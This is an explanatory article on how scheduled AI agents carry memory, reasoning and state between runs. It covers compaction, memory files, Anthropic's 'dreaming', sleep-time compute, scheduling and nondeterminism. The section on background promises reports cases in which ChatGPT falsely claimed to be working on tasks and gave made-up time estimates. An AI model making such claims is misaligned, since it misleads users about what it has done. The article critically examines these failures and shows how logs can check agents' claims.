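Anthropic says these restrictions are mainly meant to prevent distillation, in which someone uses one model's output to train another. Encryption alone did not prevent this, because someone could rewrite earlier messages to make Claude output the hidden reasoning as readable text. On newer models, the server therefore also checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged. On four models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, only the account that produced a block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic notes that this also protects private information in leaked transcripts, because a person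 reading a transcript would not see what the blocks contain.

Ordinary maintenance, such as changing an agent's model, can remove its earlier reasoning without removing the conversation. If a user switches an agent from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 on Monday evening, Tuesday's run still gets the messages, but the server drops the reasoning because Opus 5.5 can't read it. Switching from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own interface keeps the reasoning. OpenAI drops reasoning when the user changes to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family.

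Rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, can have the same effect. Anthropic gives the current time as an example of something that harnesses often update there. Updating it can make an agent lose its cache and, where the check applies, its earlier reasoning, because the change invalidates every earlier thinking block.

Developers of open-weight models usually let users read the reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain of thought as text alongside the answer. If the model called a tool during a turn, the harness must send that turn's reasoning back in all later turns; otherwise, the server ignores any reasoning sent back. Scheduled runs nearly always use tools, so a DeepSeek agent that keeps one long session probably carries forward the reasoning from most of its runs.

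Someone who runs an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, on their own computer controls all of this directly. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the reasoning while the model is calling tools and to drop it from later calls once the model has given its final answer. This is a rule for the software that assembles the prompt, and the owner could change it. The owner could also save the KV cache to disk and keep it indefinitely.

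A fresh-context run gets no earlier reasoning on any of these services, because its first request contains no old transcript, thinking blocks or response identifier. OpenAI notes that its two settings for retaining reasoning behave identically on a first request, when there is nothing to retain. The new run has access to the reasons for a decision made in Monday's run only if that run saved an explanation somewhere, such as in a note. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse to copy their internal reasoning into a reply, so it is better to ask for an ordinary explanation of the decision, although this may leave out much of what the model considered.

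### Memory stored as learned vectors

A developer with access to a model's weights can store an agent's memory as a block of keys and values that no actual text produced. One method starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent, the procedure used to train the network itself, while leaving the weights unchanged. The adjustment continues until the model, with the block in front of its prompt, responds much as it would after reading a long document. At the next scheduled run, the harness loads the block, and the model uses it as if it came from earlier tokens.

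The block has the same format as a KV cache, but while a server can rebuild an ordinary cache from the prompt, it can rebuild a learned block only by repeating the training on the original documents or transcripts. If the developer has deleted those, losing the block also means losing the information in it. Another approach adjusts some of the model's weights after each run, so that the weights carry part of the record to the next run.

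With either design, some of what a run receives from earlier runs would not be text that someone could read. The runs would still be connected only through what the system had saved, and a saved block would not change by itself between them. If a training job updated the block overnight, computation would take place between runs, but in a separate process that someone had scheduled.

For now this mainly concerns people who run open-weight models themselves, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers send the models text, images and encrypted reasoning. With Llama 3.1 70B, a learned memory block the length of 1,000 tokens would take up 328 MB, compared with about 4 kB for 1,000 tokens of text. It would also be much harder to check than a note, because the file would contain only numbers. To find out what the block did, someone would have to load it into the model and test how the answers changed.

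## What runs write down for later runs

A stored item can influence a later run's decisions only if it enters that run's context. The harness puts some stores into the prompt at the start of every run. The agent has to look up the rest, and it may have no reason to do so.

| Store | Who writes it, and when | How a later run gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness, after every message and tool call | Automatically in a shared-context run; otherwise only if the agent can search old sessions |
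| Compaction summary | Usually the model, when the context is nearly full | Automatically, in place of the older transcript |
| Memory file | The user, or the agent when it finds something worth keeping | The harness loads all or part of it; the agent has to open the rest |
| Job scratch notes | The agent, while running that job | Automatically, in later runs of the same job |
| Working files and version history | The agent, in the course of its task | The agent has to open the files or request the history |
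| Database | The harness or the agent's tools | The model sees only the rows that the harness adds or a query returns |

### Transcripts and their summaries

The transcript is the most complete of these because the harness saves every message, whether or not it matters. The next run may still not see it. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, transcripts stay in storage until the developer deletes them, but Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that each session starts with a fresh context by default.

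A shared session eventually outgrows the context window, the most text a model can take in one call. The usual remedy is compaction, which Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. When the context reaches about 90% to 95% of the window, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far, then starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. If a half-hourly heartbeat added 2,000 tokens per run, or 96,000 a day, a window of one million tokens would be 90% full after a little over nine days. From then on, the model would have only a summary of those days.

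Salle and colleagues tested what such summaries omit. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a command-line program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and after ten compactions, about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

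The scores of the two models with one-million-token windows barely changed with the frequency of compaction, probably because the agents could reread their code on disk, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. At the heartbeat's pace, the tenth compaction would come after about three months. Instructions like "don't touch the invoices folder", typed into the chat on the first day, are most at risk. They are safer in the system prompt, which the harness adds again after each compaction.

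*CompAct-Bench* (2026) found larger losses. On tasks that an agent had reliably solved before compaction, the success rate afterwards averaged 56.7%, ranging from 46.0% to 68.5% depending on which model wrote the summary. Its compaction was aggressive, which may explain part of the difference.

A summary can also be less useful if it is written without the model's reasoning. When Salle and colleagues removed the reasoning from the transcript before summarising, GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. This suggests that GPT-5.4's reasoning sometimes contained useful information that its messages and tool calls did not, but the evidence is weak because the test covered only three papers with two runs each.

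### Memory files and job notes

Claude Code has two kinds of memory file. The user writes instructions and rules in CLAUDE.md, and the agent records things like build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences in what Anthropic calls auto memory. Claude Code loads both at the start of every conversation, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kB of auto memory. According to *DevTools Summary* by Engineer's Codex, that part comes from an index file, and the agent has to open the more detailed topic files itself. Notes past the limit stay on disk, but a later run won't have them in context unless the agent opens the index file.

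According to *How Claude Code Memory Works*, a vendor's guide, the agent considers saving a note when the user corrects it, fixes a mistake it keeps making or confirms that an approach worked. Nobody is there to do these things during a scheduled run, so the run may save little unless its prompt asks for notes. The agent's notes, called auto memory, stay on the user's machine. A cloud task starts from a new copy of the repository, so it presumably gets CLAUDE.md if the repository contains it, but not these notes.

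Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (2026) describes a background process in Codex that starts when a new session opens and turns past sessions into memories. A correction made on Monday may therefore still be unprocessed when Tuesday's run begins.

In Managed Agents, a developer creates a memory store, which is a collection of text documents, and attaches it when a session starts. The store appears as a directory, which the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. The harness adds only a short description to the system prompt, giving the store's name, location, access mode and any instructions from the developer. The agent must open the documents to see what they contain, so Anthropic's example includes the instruction "Check before starting any task."

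Developers can make a store read-only, and the file system then rejects any writes. Each change creates a new version, and Anthropic keeps old versions for at least 30 days. Developers can undo a change by copying the old text back. Each store can hold 10,000 memories, after which the agent can edit existing ones but not add more. An agent that ran 48 times a day and saved one new memory each time would reach the limit in about seven months.

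OpenClaw automatically gives every run of a job that job's scratch notes, but the agent can lose a detail by leaving it out when it rewrites them.

Cloudflare lets a developer's code save a checkpoint partway through a job. In its project manager example, the code gathers the resources for a task, saves a checkpoint labelled "prepared", gives the task to another agent and then saves a second checkpoint labelled "executed". If the platform restarts while the other agent is working, the recovery code receives the "prepared" checkpoint and doesn't have to gather the resources again. The checkpoint contains only the data the developer chose to save.

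### Working files, version history and databases

Agents also leave information in the files they work on. OpenAI's *Automations* lets users of the version-control program Git choose whether a scheduled Codex run edits the project folder or a separate working copy. A later run can miss changes in a separate copy as easily as it can miss the unmerged branches of Claude Code's cloud tasks.

Git stores a snapshot of the files at each commit, along with the date, the author and a message. Comparing two snapshots shows exactly what a run changed, but the reason for the change is available only if the agent wrote it in the message or the files. A message like "Update prices" explains little. Most of the history also stays out of the agent's context until the agent requests it.

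Databases are better suited to facts with a fixed format, such as a task's status or due date. They can also hold the agent's schedule. On Cloudflare's platform, an in-memory timer set to check on a delivery in ten minutes would be lost if the platform unloaded the agent after two minutes, but a schedule saved in the database would still wake the agent.

A database also limits what a run can record. If a table of suppliers has a column for whether each one is active but none for the reason, a run can mark a supplier inactive but can't record why in that table.

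### Where information gets lost

For a fact from one run to affect another, the earlier run has to save it, the later run has to load it, and the model has to use it. The probability that all three happen is

$$P(\text{saved})\times P(\text{loaded}\mid\text{saved})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{loaded}).$$

If each step works nine times out of ten, the fact has its intended effect only 73% of the time.

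When a model saves a note, it has to predict what a later run will need. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries tend to lose specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules first. Notes can also overstate a user's confidence in a claim, as some did in an experiment described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers edited the notes, agents tested in a new session relied on the claim less.

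If a store is small, the harness can load all of it. If it is large, the harness has to cut it off somewhere or search it. A keyword search for "supplier" may miss a note about a "vendor". Embedding search reduces this problem by converting each text to a vector that represents its meaning. It usually scores a note m against a query q by the angle between their vectors,

$$\text{score}(q,m)=\frac{e(q)\cdot e(m)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(m)\rVert},$$

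and gives the model the few notes with the highest scores. This formula takes no account of dates. A customer's old address and new address match the query about equally well, so the model may receive both without knowing which is current.

Saving everything doesn't solve the problem either. Salle and colleagues saved the complete old context to a file and included the file's location in the summary. On the paper-reproduction test, the two models with large context windows scored about as well as they did with the summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

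### Three runs and a supplier

Suppose an agent orders packing boxes every Monday from the cheapest supplier. Each run starts with a fresh context, into which the harness loads one memory file. On 5 October, supplier B's price list shows €4.10 for a pack that normally costs about €41. The model reasons that the price probably has a misplaced decimal point and that B would cancel an order at that price. It orders from supplier A for €44 and saves only "Ignore supplier B" to the memory file.

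By 12 October, B has corrected its price to €41. The agent reads the note, skips B without checking its prices and pays A €44 again.

On 19 October, A raises its price to €52. The agent looks at B's list, which still shows €41. The note contains the first run's conclusion but not its reasoning, so the agent doesn't know that the problem was a price and can't tell whether it has been fixed. The note could equally refer to late deliveries, a legal dispute or an order from the owner. If the agent follows the note, it may waste €11, and if it doesn't, it may break a rule that a person set.

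The agent could have saved this note instead:

> The agent skipped supplier B on 5 October 2026 because B's price list at 09:02 that day showed a pack of boxes at €4.10, and the usual price is about €41. The decimal point was probably misplaced. The agent made this decision itself, and it applies only to box orders. Check B's price at every run. If it is above €30, use B again and delete this note. This note expires on 2 November 2026.

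*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes any stored item by six properties. These help show what the short note lacks.

| Property | What it covers | "Ignore supplier B" | The longer note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits the item to influence an action | Unknown: the owner's rule or the agent's guess | The agent's own decision, which a later run may reverse |
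| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and times it applies to | Apparently every order, forever | Box orders until 2 November |
| Mutability | Whether it can change, expire or be locked | No guidance | The agent should delete it once the price is normal |
| Provenance | Its source, its date and any later processing | None | B's price list, 5 October, 09:02 |
| Recoverability | Whether the item and the decisions it led to can be undone | Easy to delete, but no sign of which orders it affected | Any affected orders date from 5 October or later |
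| Actionability | Whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment | A policy | Evidence, with a test to apply |

With the longer note, the run on 12 October would have checked B's price, found €41, ordered from B and deleted the note, so the run on 19 October would not have seen it. If the list had still shown €4.10, the agent would have skipped B again, this time for a reason it could check.

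The expiry date covers cases where the check never succeeds, perhaps because B has taken down its price list. It works only if the harness deletes expired notes or the agent knows the date and follows the instruction. Anthropic warns that Claude treats its memory files as context, "not enforced configuration", so Claude may not follow even a well-written note.

The misplaced decimal point was also only a guess, which a later run can reconsider if the original price list still exists. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can revise its notes while the recorded history stays unchanged, so it can check old conclusions against the evidence. There is less research on undoing stored mistakes than on finding stored items. Ding and colleagues count 269 works on retrieval and 27 on rollback, although they don't claim to cover the whole field.

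### How well agents use memory across sessions

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents act on facts from earlier sessions. For example, a simulated customer agrees on a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to issue it in a later session without being told the amount again. Agents with no memory never succeeded at such tasks, though they solved 83% to 100% of the tasks that needed no earlier facts. Agents with memory solved 55% to 100% of the tasks that depended on a single earlier fact.

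The results varied more when the customer changed the fact between sessions and the agent had to use the latest version. These are the ranges across three kinds of work for one model, gpt-4.1-mini:

| Memory | Success with changed facts |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 95–100% |
| Fact list that overwrites old values | 75–100% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% |
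| Fact list plus embedding search | 50–80% |
| Embedding search alone | 35–70% |

Adding search to the fact list made it less reliable because the search returned values that the list had already replaced. Even when embedding search found the latest value, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since a human check showed that the automatic scoring missed some uses. Mishra and Mishra used fairly old models for most of the study, but a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

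*MemoryArena* has harder tasks, which average about seven dependent parts, each in its own session. An agent might buy a television and later have to choose a stand that fits it. An agent using a small GPT-5 model averaged a 16% success rate with the full history, 12% to 14% with dedicated memory systems and 17% to 20% with search. Search helped most on web research, where the history of a single part could exceed 120,000 tokens. Keyword search raised the success rate there to 28%, from 6% with the full history. No method planned any of the group trips correctly.

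Companies report much better results. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the retailer Rakuten credits memory with cutting first-pass errors by 97%. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks or what the reduction was measured against, so outsiders can't check the figure.

Memory can also make an agent worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then wrote general lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in one update, it still solved all 19.

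Some of that drop could be due to chance, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model had just solved. In a larger test, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy still fell, though by less, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

Newer agents that managed their own memory improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to 80%, then fell to 68%, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%.

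To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its memory. Its accuracy was 43.2% when it rewrote existing notes, 50.0% when it could only add notes, and 70.0% when it added them without seeing the old ones. Accuracy was 76.6% when the memory held the original solution records and no general lessons. Among other faults, they found that rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as "Ignore supplier B" omits the wrong price. Keeping the original records avoids this, but the records grow with every run, and once they no longer fit in the context, the agent has to search them.

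## What can run while the agent is dormant

When a scheduled agent starts a run, it may find a finished software build, a report from another agent, or a memory file that a separate job rewrote overnight. Some of that work may have involved a language model, but in each case a separate process with its own start time did it.

### Programs that run without a model

Claude Code can start a command in the background, such as a long test suite, and end its turn while the command runs. It can also start a monitor, a script that watches something and sends each line of its output back to the session. If a monitor is following a server's log, the model generates nothing until a line arrives. Anthropic says using a monitor often takes fewer tokens than running the model on a timer to check for changes.

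When a user closes a session and resumes it later, Claude Code doesn't restart the background commands and monitors that were running. If the agent sets up a monitor on Monday to report a failed build and the user closes the session that evening, the monitor won't be running on Tuesday until someone asks the agent to start it again. Claude Code does restore recurring jobs that are less than seven days old, but not the runs they missed.

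Hermes can run scheduled jobs without calling the model. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* describes jobs in which a timer runs a script and the harness sends whatever the script prints to the user's chat. In its example, a user asks for a message whenever the computer's memory is more than 85% full. The agent writes a short script and schedules it to run every five minutes. The script runs without any model calls and prints nothing while memory use is below the limit. Its alerts arrive in the same chat as the agent's replies, though the model's only contribution was to write the script, perhaps weeks earlier.

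### Subagents and background requests

Sometimes a model is generating text while the agent appears idle. An agent can delegate part of its work to a subagent, which has its own prompt, context and tools. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a lead agent that runs an investigation while subagents go through error logs, metrics and support tickets. If the harness lets subagents continue after the lead agent's run ends, they can work while the lead agent is dormant. Their reasoning stays in their own contexts, and the lead agent gets only what they report or save in shared files.

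A single model call can also outlast the connection that started it. With OpenAI's background mode, the harness submits a request and later uses the response's identifier to check whether it is queued, in progress or in a final state. For GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes a discount on background requests that can take up to two or eight hours. A request submitted at 11 p.m. might still be queued or in progress at 3 a.m. The agent isn't dormant in this case, because a run lasts until its final output, but a user looking at a silent chat couldn't tell the difference.

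OpenAI's *Async tool calling* covers the opposite case, in which the model continues working while a slow tool runs. The developer, not OpenAI, runs the tool and manages the job. When the tool finishes, the developer's application has to send the result in a later request with the original call's ID. If the application crashes before then, the transcript will contain a tool call with no result, and OpenAI won't supply one.

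### Dreaming

Consolidation is a separate job that rereads past sessions and rewrites the agent's memory. Codex does something like this when a new session opens. Anthropic's version for Managed Agents, called "dreaming", is probably the closest any commercial product comes to an agent that thinks between runs. Anthropic launched it in May 2026 and still classes it as a research preview.

According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer creates a dream by specifying a memory store, 1 to 100 past sessions, a model, and optional instructions such as "Focus on coding-style preferences". The service copies the store and opens a new session, in which the model reads the memories and transcripts. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. It makes these changes in the copy, so the original store stays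 the same. A dream usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours, depending on how many transcripts it covers. For an agent that starts a new session every half hour, the 100-session limit covers about two days of work.

A dream starts only when a person or a program requests one. Anthropic's announcement describes dreaming as "a scheduled process". Unsigned notes on an Anthropic talk, *Memory and dreaming self learning agents talk*, list three triggers: a timer, the end of a task, and a manual start in Anthropic's web console.

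When the dream ends, the developer can inspect the new store and either delete it or attach it to future sessions. Anthropic says dreaming can also update memory automatically. Since a dream never modifies its input, this presumably means software attaches the new store without a person's approval.

Any run that starts during a dream still uses the old store. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes would run about four times during a two-hour dream, and anything it saved in those runs would go into the old store after the service had made the copy. A developer who then switched to the new store could lose those notes.

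Dreaming could help the agent that orders packing boxes. Its note "Ignore supplier B" omitted the reason, but the transcript of the 5 October run contains the price list with the €4.10 pack. A dream that read this transcript could add the missing price to the note. It could also make the note worse, for example by turning it into a general rule against cheap suppliers.

Whether the dream counts as the agent thinking depends on what "the agent" includes. If it includes every job that maintains the agent's memory, then a model does run as part of the agent overnight. But the dream has different instructions and may use a different model. It works from transcripts of finished sessions and doesn't resume the reasoning in them. The agent's next run gets the rewritten memories, but the reasoning behind the changes stays in the dream's own session. Anthropic keeps that session's transcript, along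 with the dream's start and end times and token count.

### The sleep-time compute experiments

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested whether processing of this kind improves later answers. They noted that a model is typically idle between queries, even when much of the material for the next query, such as a code repository, is already available. To imitate this situation, they split maths problems into a context c and a question q. A model first saw only the context, drew inferences from it and wrote a new version, c′. When the question arrived, the model answered from c′ with a smaller token budget, b, than the budget B it would otherwise have needed:

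$$\text{prepare}(c)\to c',\qquad \text{answer}_b(q,c')\to a,\qquad b\ll B.$$

One context describes a game in which two players take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack of n, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Before seeing a question, a model could work out that the second player wins whenever n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The question is then how many values of n up to 2,024 let the second player win. With the rule already in the context, the model only has to count the values with each remainder, which gives 404 + 405 = 809.

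Models that prepared in advance needed about a fifth as many tokens at answer time to reach the same accuracy, both on school-level problems and on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school-level problems and up to 18% on the AIME problems. The benefit was largest when the question was easy to predict from the context.

Preparation didn't always help, and OpenAI's o1 gained little from it. On the school-level problems, five sets of preparatory notes generally worked better than ten, and with the largest answer budgets the models did slightly better without any notes. In a test where a coding agent had to edit the right files, preparation cut token use by up to about a third at low budgets but lowered the score at high ones. These models are old by now, and newer ones may benefit to a different degree.

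Preparation also uses tokens. Lin and colleagues counted a token generated while a user waits as ten times as expensive as one generated in advance. If preparation takes p tokens and serves N questions, the average cost per question is

$$\frac{p}{N}+10b,\quad\text{compared with }10B\text{ without preparation}.$$

Suppose preparation takes 20,000 tokens and cuts each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. If answer tokens count ten times as much as preparation tokens, ten questions average 2,000 + 2,000 = 4,000 weighted tokens each, compared with 10,000 without preparation. This 2.5-fold reduction happens to match the largest one in the experiments, also with ten questions per context. With only one question, the total is 22,000, more than twice as much as without preparation. If all tokens count equally, preparation uses more even with ten questions, averaging 2,200 tokens per question instead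 of 1,000. Usually nobody is waiting for a scheduled run, so the tenfold weighting is hard to justify there. Overnight preparation makes more sense for an agent that also answers people's questions during the day.

The preparation can also record guesses as facts. Lin and colleagues instructed the model to consider the possible conclusions when it was unsure, then replace the old facts with the most likely new ones. In a later call, the model could read such a guess without being able to tell that it was one, much as the supplier note didn't show that the agent had guessed about the decimal point.

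Later evidence from products is thin. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The announcement doesn't give the original rate, but a sixfold rise means the agents had been completing at most about 17% of the tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, GPT-5.4 did worse after repeatedly rewriting its own lessons. Dreaming also involves rewriting, so it may carry a similar risk, though a dream can go back to the original transcripts, which may avoid some of the damage.

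### Training between runs

The model's weights could also change while the agent is dormant, a case that the formal model excludes by assumption. Training the model overnight on Monday's transcript would not continue the reasoning in it. The training program would adjust the weights to make the text more probable, and the developer would then load the new weights for the next run.

A separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B for each agent would take 140 GB. Low-rank adaptation, a standard method, makes this much cheaper by leaving a weight matrix W unchanged and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

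$$W'=W+BA.$$

One of the model's matrices has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can already schedule such a job every night.

The commercial products covered so far store an agent's memories as text rather than in the model's weights. A provider may train a future model on past conversations, but that training reaches users as a new model version. Agents whose weights change after every run still appear to be mainly research projects in late 2026.

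When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT used a program called a router to decide whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answered each message. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The same question could therefore go to a different model a week later, even if neither model's weights had changed.

### Promises to work in the background

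Chatbots have repeatedly claimed to be working on something when no process was running. TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes one case. An editor gave ChatGPT nine photos of printed tables, with about 250 entries in total, and asked for a spreadsheet. ChatGPT replied that it would transcribe them and that its next message would contain a download link. An hour later nothing had arrived, and when he asked how much longer it would take, ChatGPT answered "About 2–3 hours".

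The next day there was still no spreadsheet. When he asked again, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't keep working once a message had ended, but also that his question about the time had "paused the build". These statements conflict, because there was no build to pause if work stops when a message ends. After more failed attempts, ChatGPT wrote that it had been wrong to describe the first stage as in progress. The model generated these admissions from the conversation, just as it had generated the promise. The last one is credible because it fits how the system works, and the editor would otherwise have had little reason to trust it.

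Other users describe similar experiences. PC Gamer's *I have been fooled Reddit user endures the roasting of a lifetime* covers someone who spent more than two weeks working on a book with ChatGPT and then couldn't download it. When the reporter asked for an illustrated *Moby-Dick*, ChatGPT claimed that its PDF tools were "temporarily unavailable" and suggested settling more details while he waited. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, one user claims to have seen the problem more than 1,000 times. These anecdotes show that the problem occurs, but they can't establish how common it is.

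Nobody has established the cause in these cases. TechRadar blames the model's tendency to be helpful. In the bug report *GPT 5 responds with report back when done*, a user of the coding tool Cursor wrote that GPT-5 would say it had started a large task and would report back, and then the thread ended. The user guessed that the model was trying to use a feature that exists in ChatGPT but not in Cursor. That is plausible, since whether a model can report back later depends on the harness.

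OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, covers promises of future work at least in general terms. It requires models to be forthright about their capabilities and actions, to be explicit when they can't carry out an instruction, and, by default, not to make intentionally untrue statements. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, compliance with the Model Spec as a whole was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but these figures don't isolate promises of future work.

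*GPT 5*, a third-party page, reproduces what it presents as ChatGPT's system prompt from August 2025. The text forbids the model from estimating how long future work will take or asking users to wait, because it can't work in the background. OpenAI did not publish this text, so it may not be genuine. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests that developers instruct the model not to end its turn while it still has authorised work to do. If the model would otherwise end with a plan or a suggested next step, it should carry that out first.

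### Checking what an agent claims about its dormant period

Models' reports about their own processing are unreliable because models usually can't observe it. OpenAI's *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features* explains that ChatGPT has no access to logs and can't see how its systems are running. It can name the features active in the current chat, but it may report that a tool is unavailable without having tried it. OpenAI suggests that users correct such a mistake by typing "You now have access to memory." If one sentence from the user can change what ChatGPT reports about its abilities, the report is weak evidence about the system.

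If an agent writes "I have been thinking about this since yesterday", that doesn't show that any model was running overnight. Without timestamps or logs in its context, a run has no way to check. The evidence has to come from records made by the harness, the operating system or the provider.

| Claim | Records that would confirm it | Records that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "I have been thinking about this since yesterday" | Model calls during the dormant period, with this subject in their input | A complete call log with no such calls |
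| "I am working on it now" | A response in progress, an active subagent or a running program | No active process, or a response that has already ended |
| "I will get back to you" | A stored timer, or a running job that will wake the agent when it finishes | No timer and no such job |
| "I have been watching the server all night" | Regular checks in the scheduler's or monitor's log | A log that stops when the session closed |
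| "I went over my notes overnight" | A completed dream whose output store is attached to this session | No dream, or a session that still uses the old store |
| "I have learned from last week's mistakes" | A changed memory file in this run's context, or newly trained weights | The same memories and the same weights as last week |

A call log can refute a claim only if it's complete. An agent's script might call a model through another account, and those calls wouldn't appear in the main account's usage.

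Suppose an agent's Monday run ends at 6 p.m., a dream runs from 2:00 to 2:50 a.m., and the next run starts at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The agent then tells its owner that it has been thinking about a late delivery since Monday. The records show that the model ran for 50 minutes of the 15 hours between runs. The dream's transcript would show whether it worked on the delivery. If it did, the owner still has to check which memory store the Tuesday session used, because nothing from the dream would have reached that session if the old store was attached.

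## Why the same schedule can produce different actions

A scheduled agent's start time can usually be predicted to within a known delay. Its actions are much harder to predict because the data, the stored notes, the model and even the rounding on the server can differ from run to run.

### When a run starts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code deliberately delays most recurring jobs by up to half the gap to the next run, with a maximum of 30 minutes. A job scheduled for 7 and 37 minutes past each hour can start up to 15 minutes late. If its delay is 14 minutes, it runs at 21 and 51 minutes past. Evenly spaced jobs have the same delay every time, so the owner can predict the next run after seeing one. The delay can vary if the gaps are uneven. One-time jobs set for the hour or half hour start up to 90 seconds early.

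Claude Code doesn't catch up on missed runs. Suppose a job is due every ten minutes and the agent is busy with a long request from 9:05 to 10:05. Six runs come due in that hour, but the job runs only once, when the agent becomes idle. Claude Code also deletes a session's recurring jobs after seven days, so a job that has run every morning for a week will not run on the eighth morning unless the user has recreated it.

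Cloudflare doesn't make up missed runs either, but it may deliver the same run twice, because it promises "at-least-once" delivery in *Scheduled tasks*. A system with this guarantee sends a job again if it can't confirm that the first delivery succeeded, for example because of a crash. This avoids losing runs, but an agent assigned to pay a €300 invoice might pay it twice. A second run with a fresh context would have no record of the first payment unless it looked for one.

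The usual protection is a key that identifies the scheduled occurrence and is the same for both deliveries. Cloudflare passes such a key to the developer's code, which can save it and refuse to act on the same key again. The code could still crash after making the payment but before saving the key, so it's safer to send the key to the payment service if that service can reject duplicates.

Two runs can also overlap. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* notes that fixed-interval schedules prevent this but calendar-style ones don't. If a calendar-style schedule starts a twelve-minute job every ten minutes, two runs will be active for two minutes at a time and might answer the same email. To prevent a duplicate reply, the code would need a key based on the email, because the two runs are separate scheduled occurrences and would have different occurrence keys.

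### What changes between runs

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) classifies the causes of variation by where they enter the system. Five of these causes matter most for scheduled agents, and starting a run with a fresh context removes only part of one of them.

| Cause | Does a fresh context remove it? | What can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | No | A fixed random seed, if everything else is identical |
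| Numerical differences on shared servers | No | Software that always adds numbers in the same order |
| Changed outside data | No | Recorded data, which is suitable only for tests |
| A replaced model version | No | A fixed version, as far as the provider allows it |
| Accumulated stored state | Partly: it removes the old transcript, but memory files and edited documents remain | Restoring or clearing the stored state |

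### Random sampling

The probabilities from which the software draws each token come from scores, z, that the model gives to the possible tokens. A setting called temperature, T, determines how strongly the highest scores dominate:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose an agent is choosing between archiving and answering an email, and the token "archive" scores 2.2 points higher than "answer". If no other token is likely, the agent archives the email about 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the token with the highest score.

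One different token can lead to a different tool call, whose result then enters the context and influences every later step. Developers can fix the seed of the random number generator to repeat the same draws, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that this reproduces the run only if the weights, context and numerical computation are also the same.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical across runs, the sequences of tool calls scored 0.87 and the arguments, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. The final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Vague requests produced more variation than clear ones. Differences in arguments were mostly harmless, but tasks with consistent tool sequences had a success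 rate of 90%, compared with 61% for the others. The models are now old. Most tasks took only two or three tool calls, so longer jobs may vary more.

### Numerical differences on shared servers

An LLM's output often varies between identical requests even at a temperature of zero, which should make it repeatable. In a September 2025 test described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

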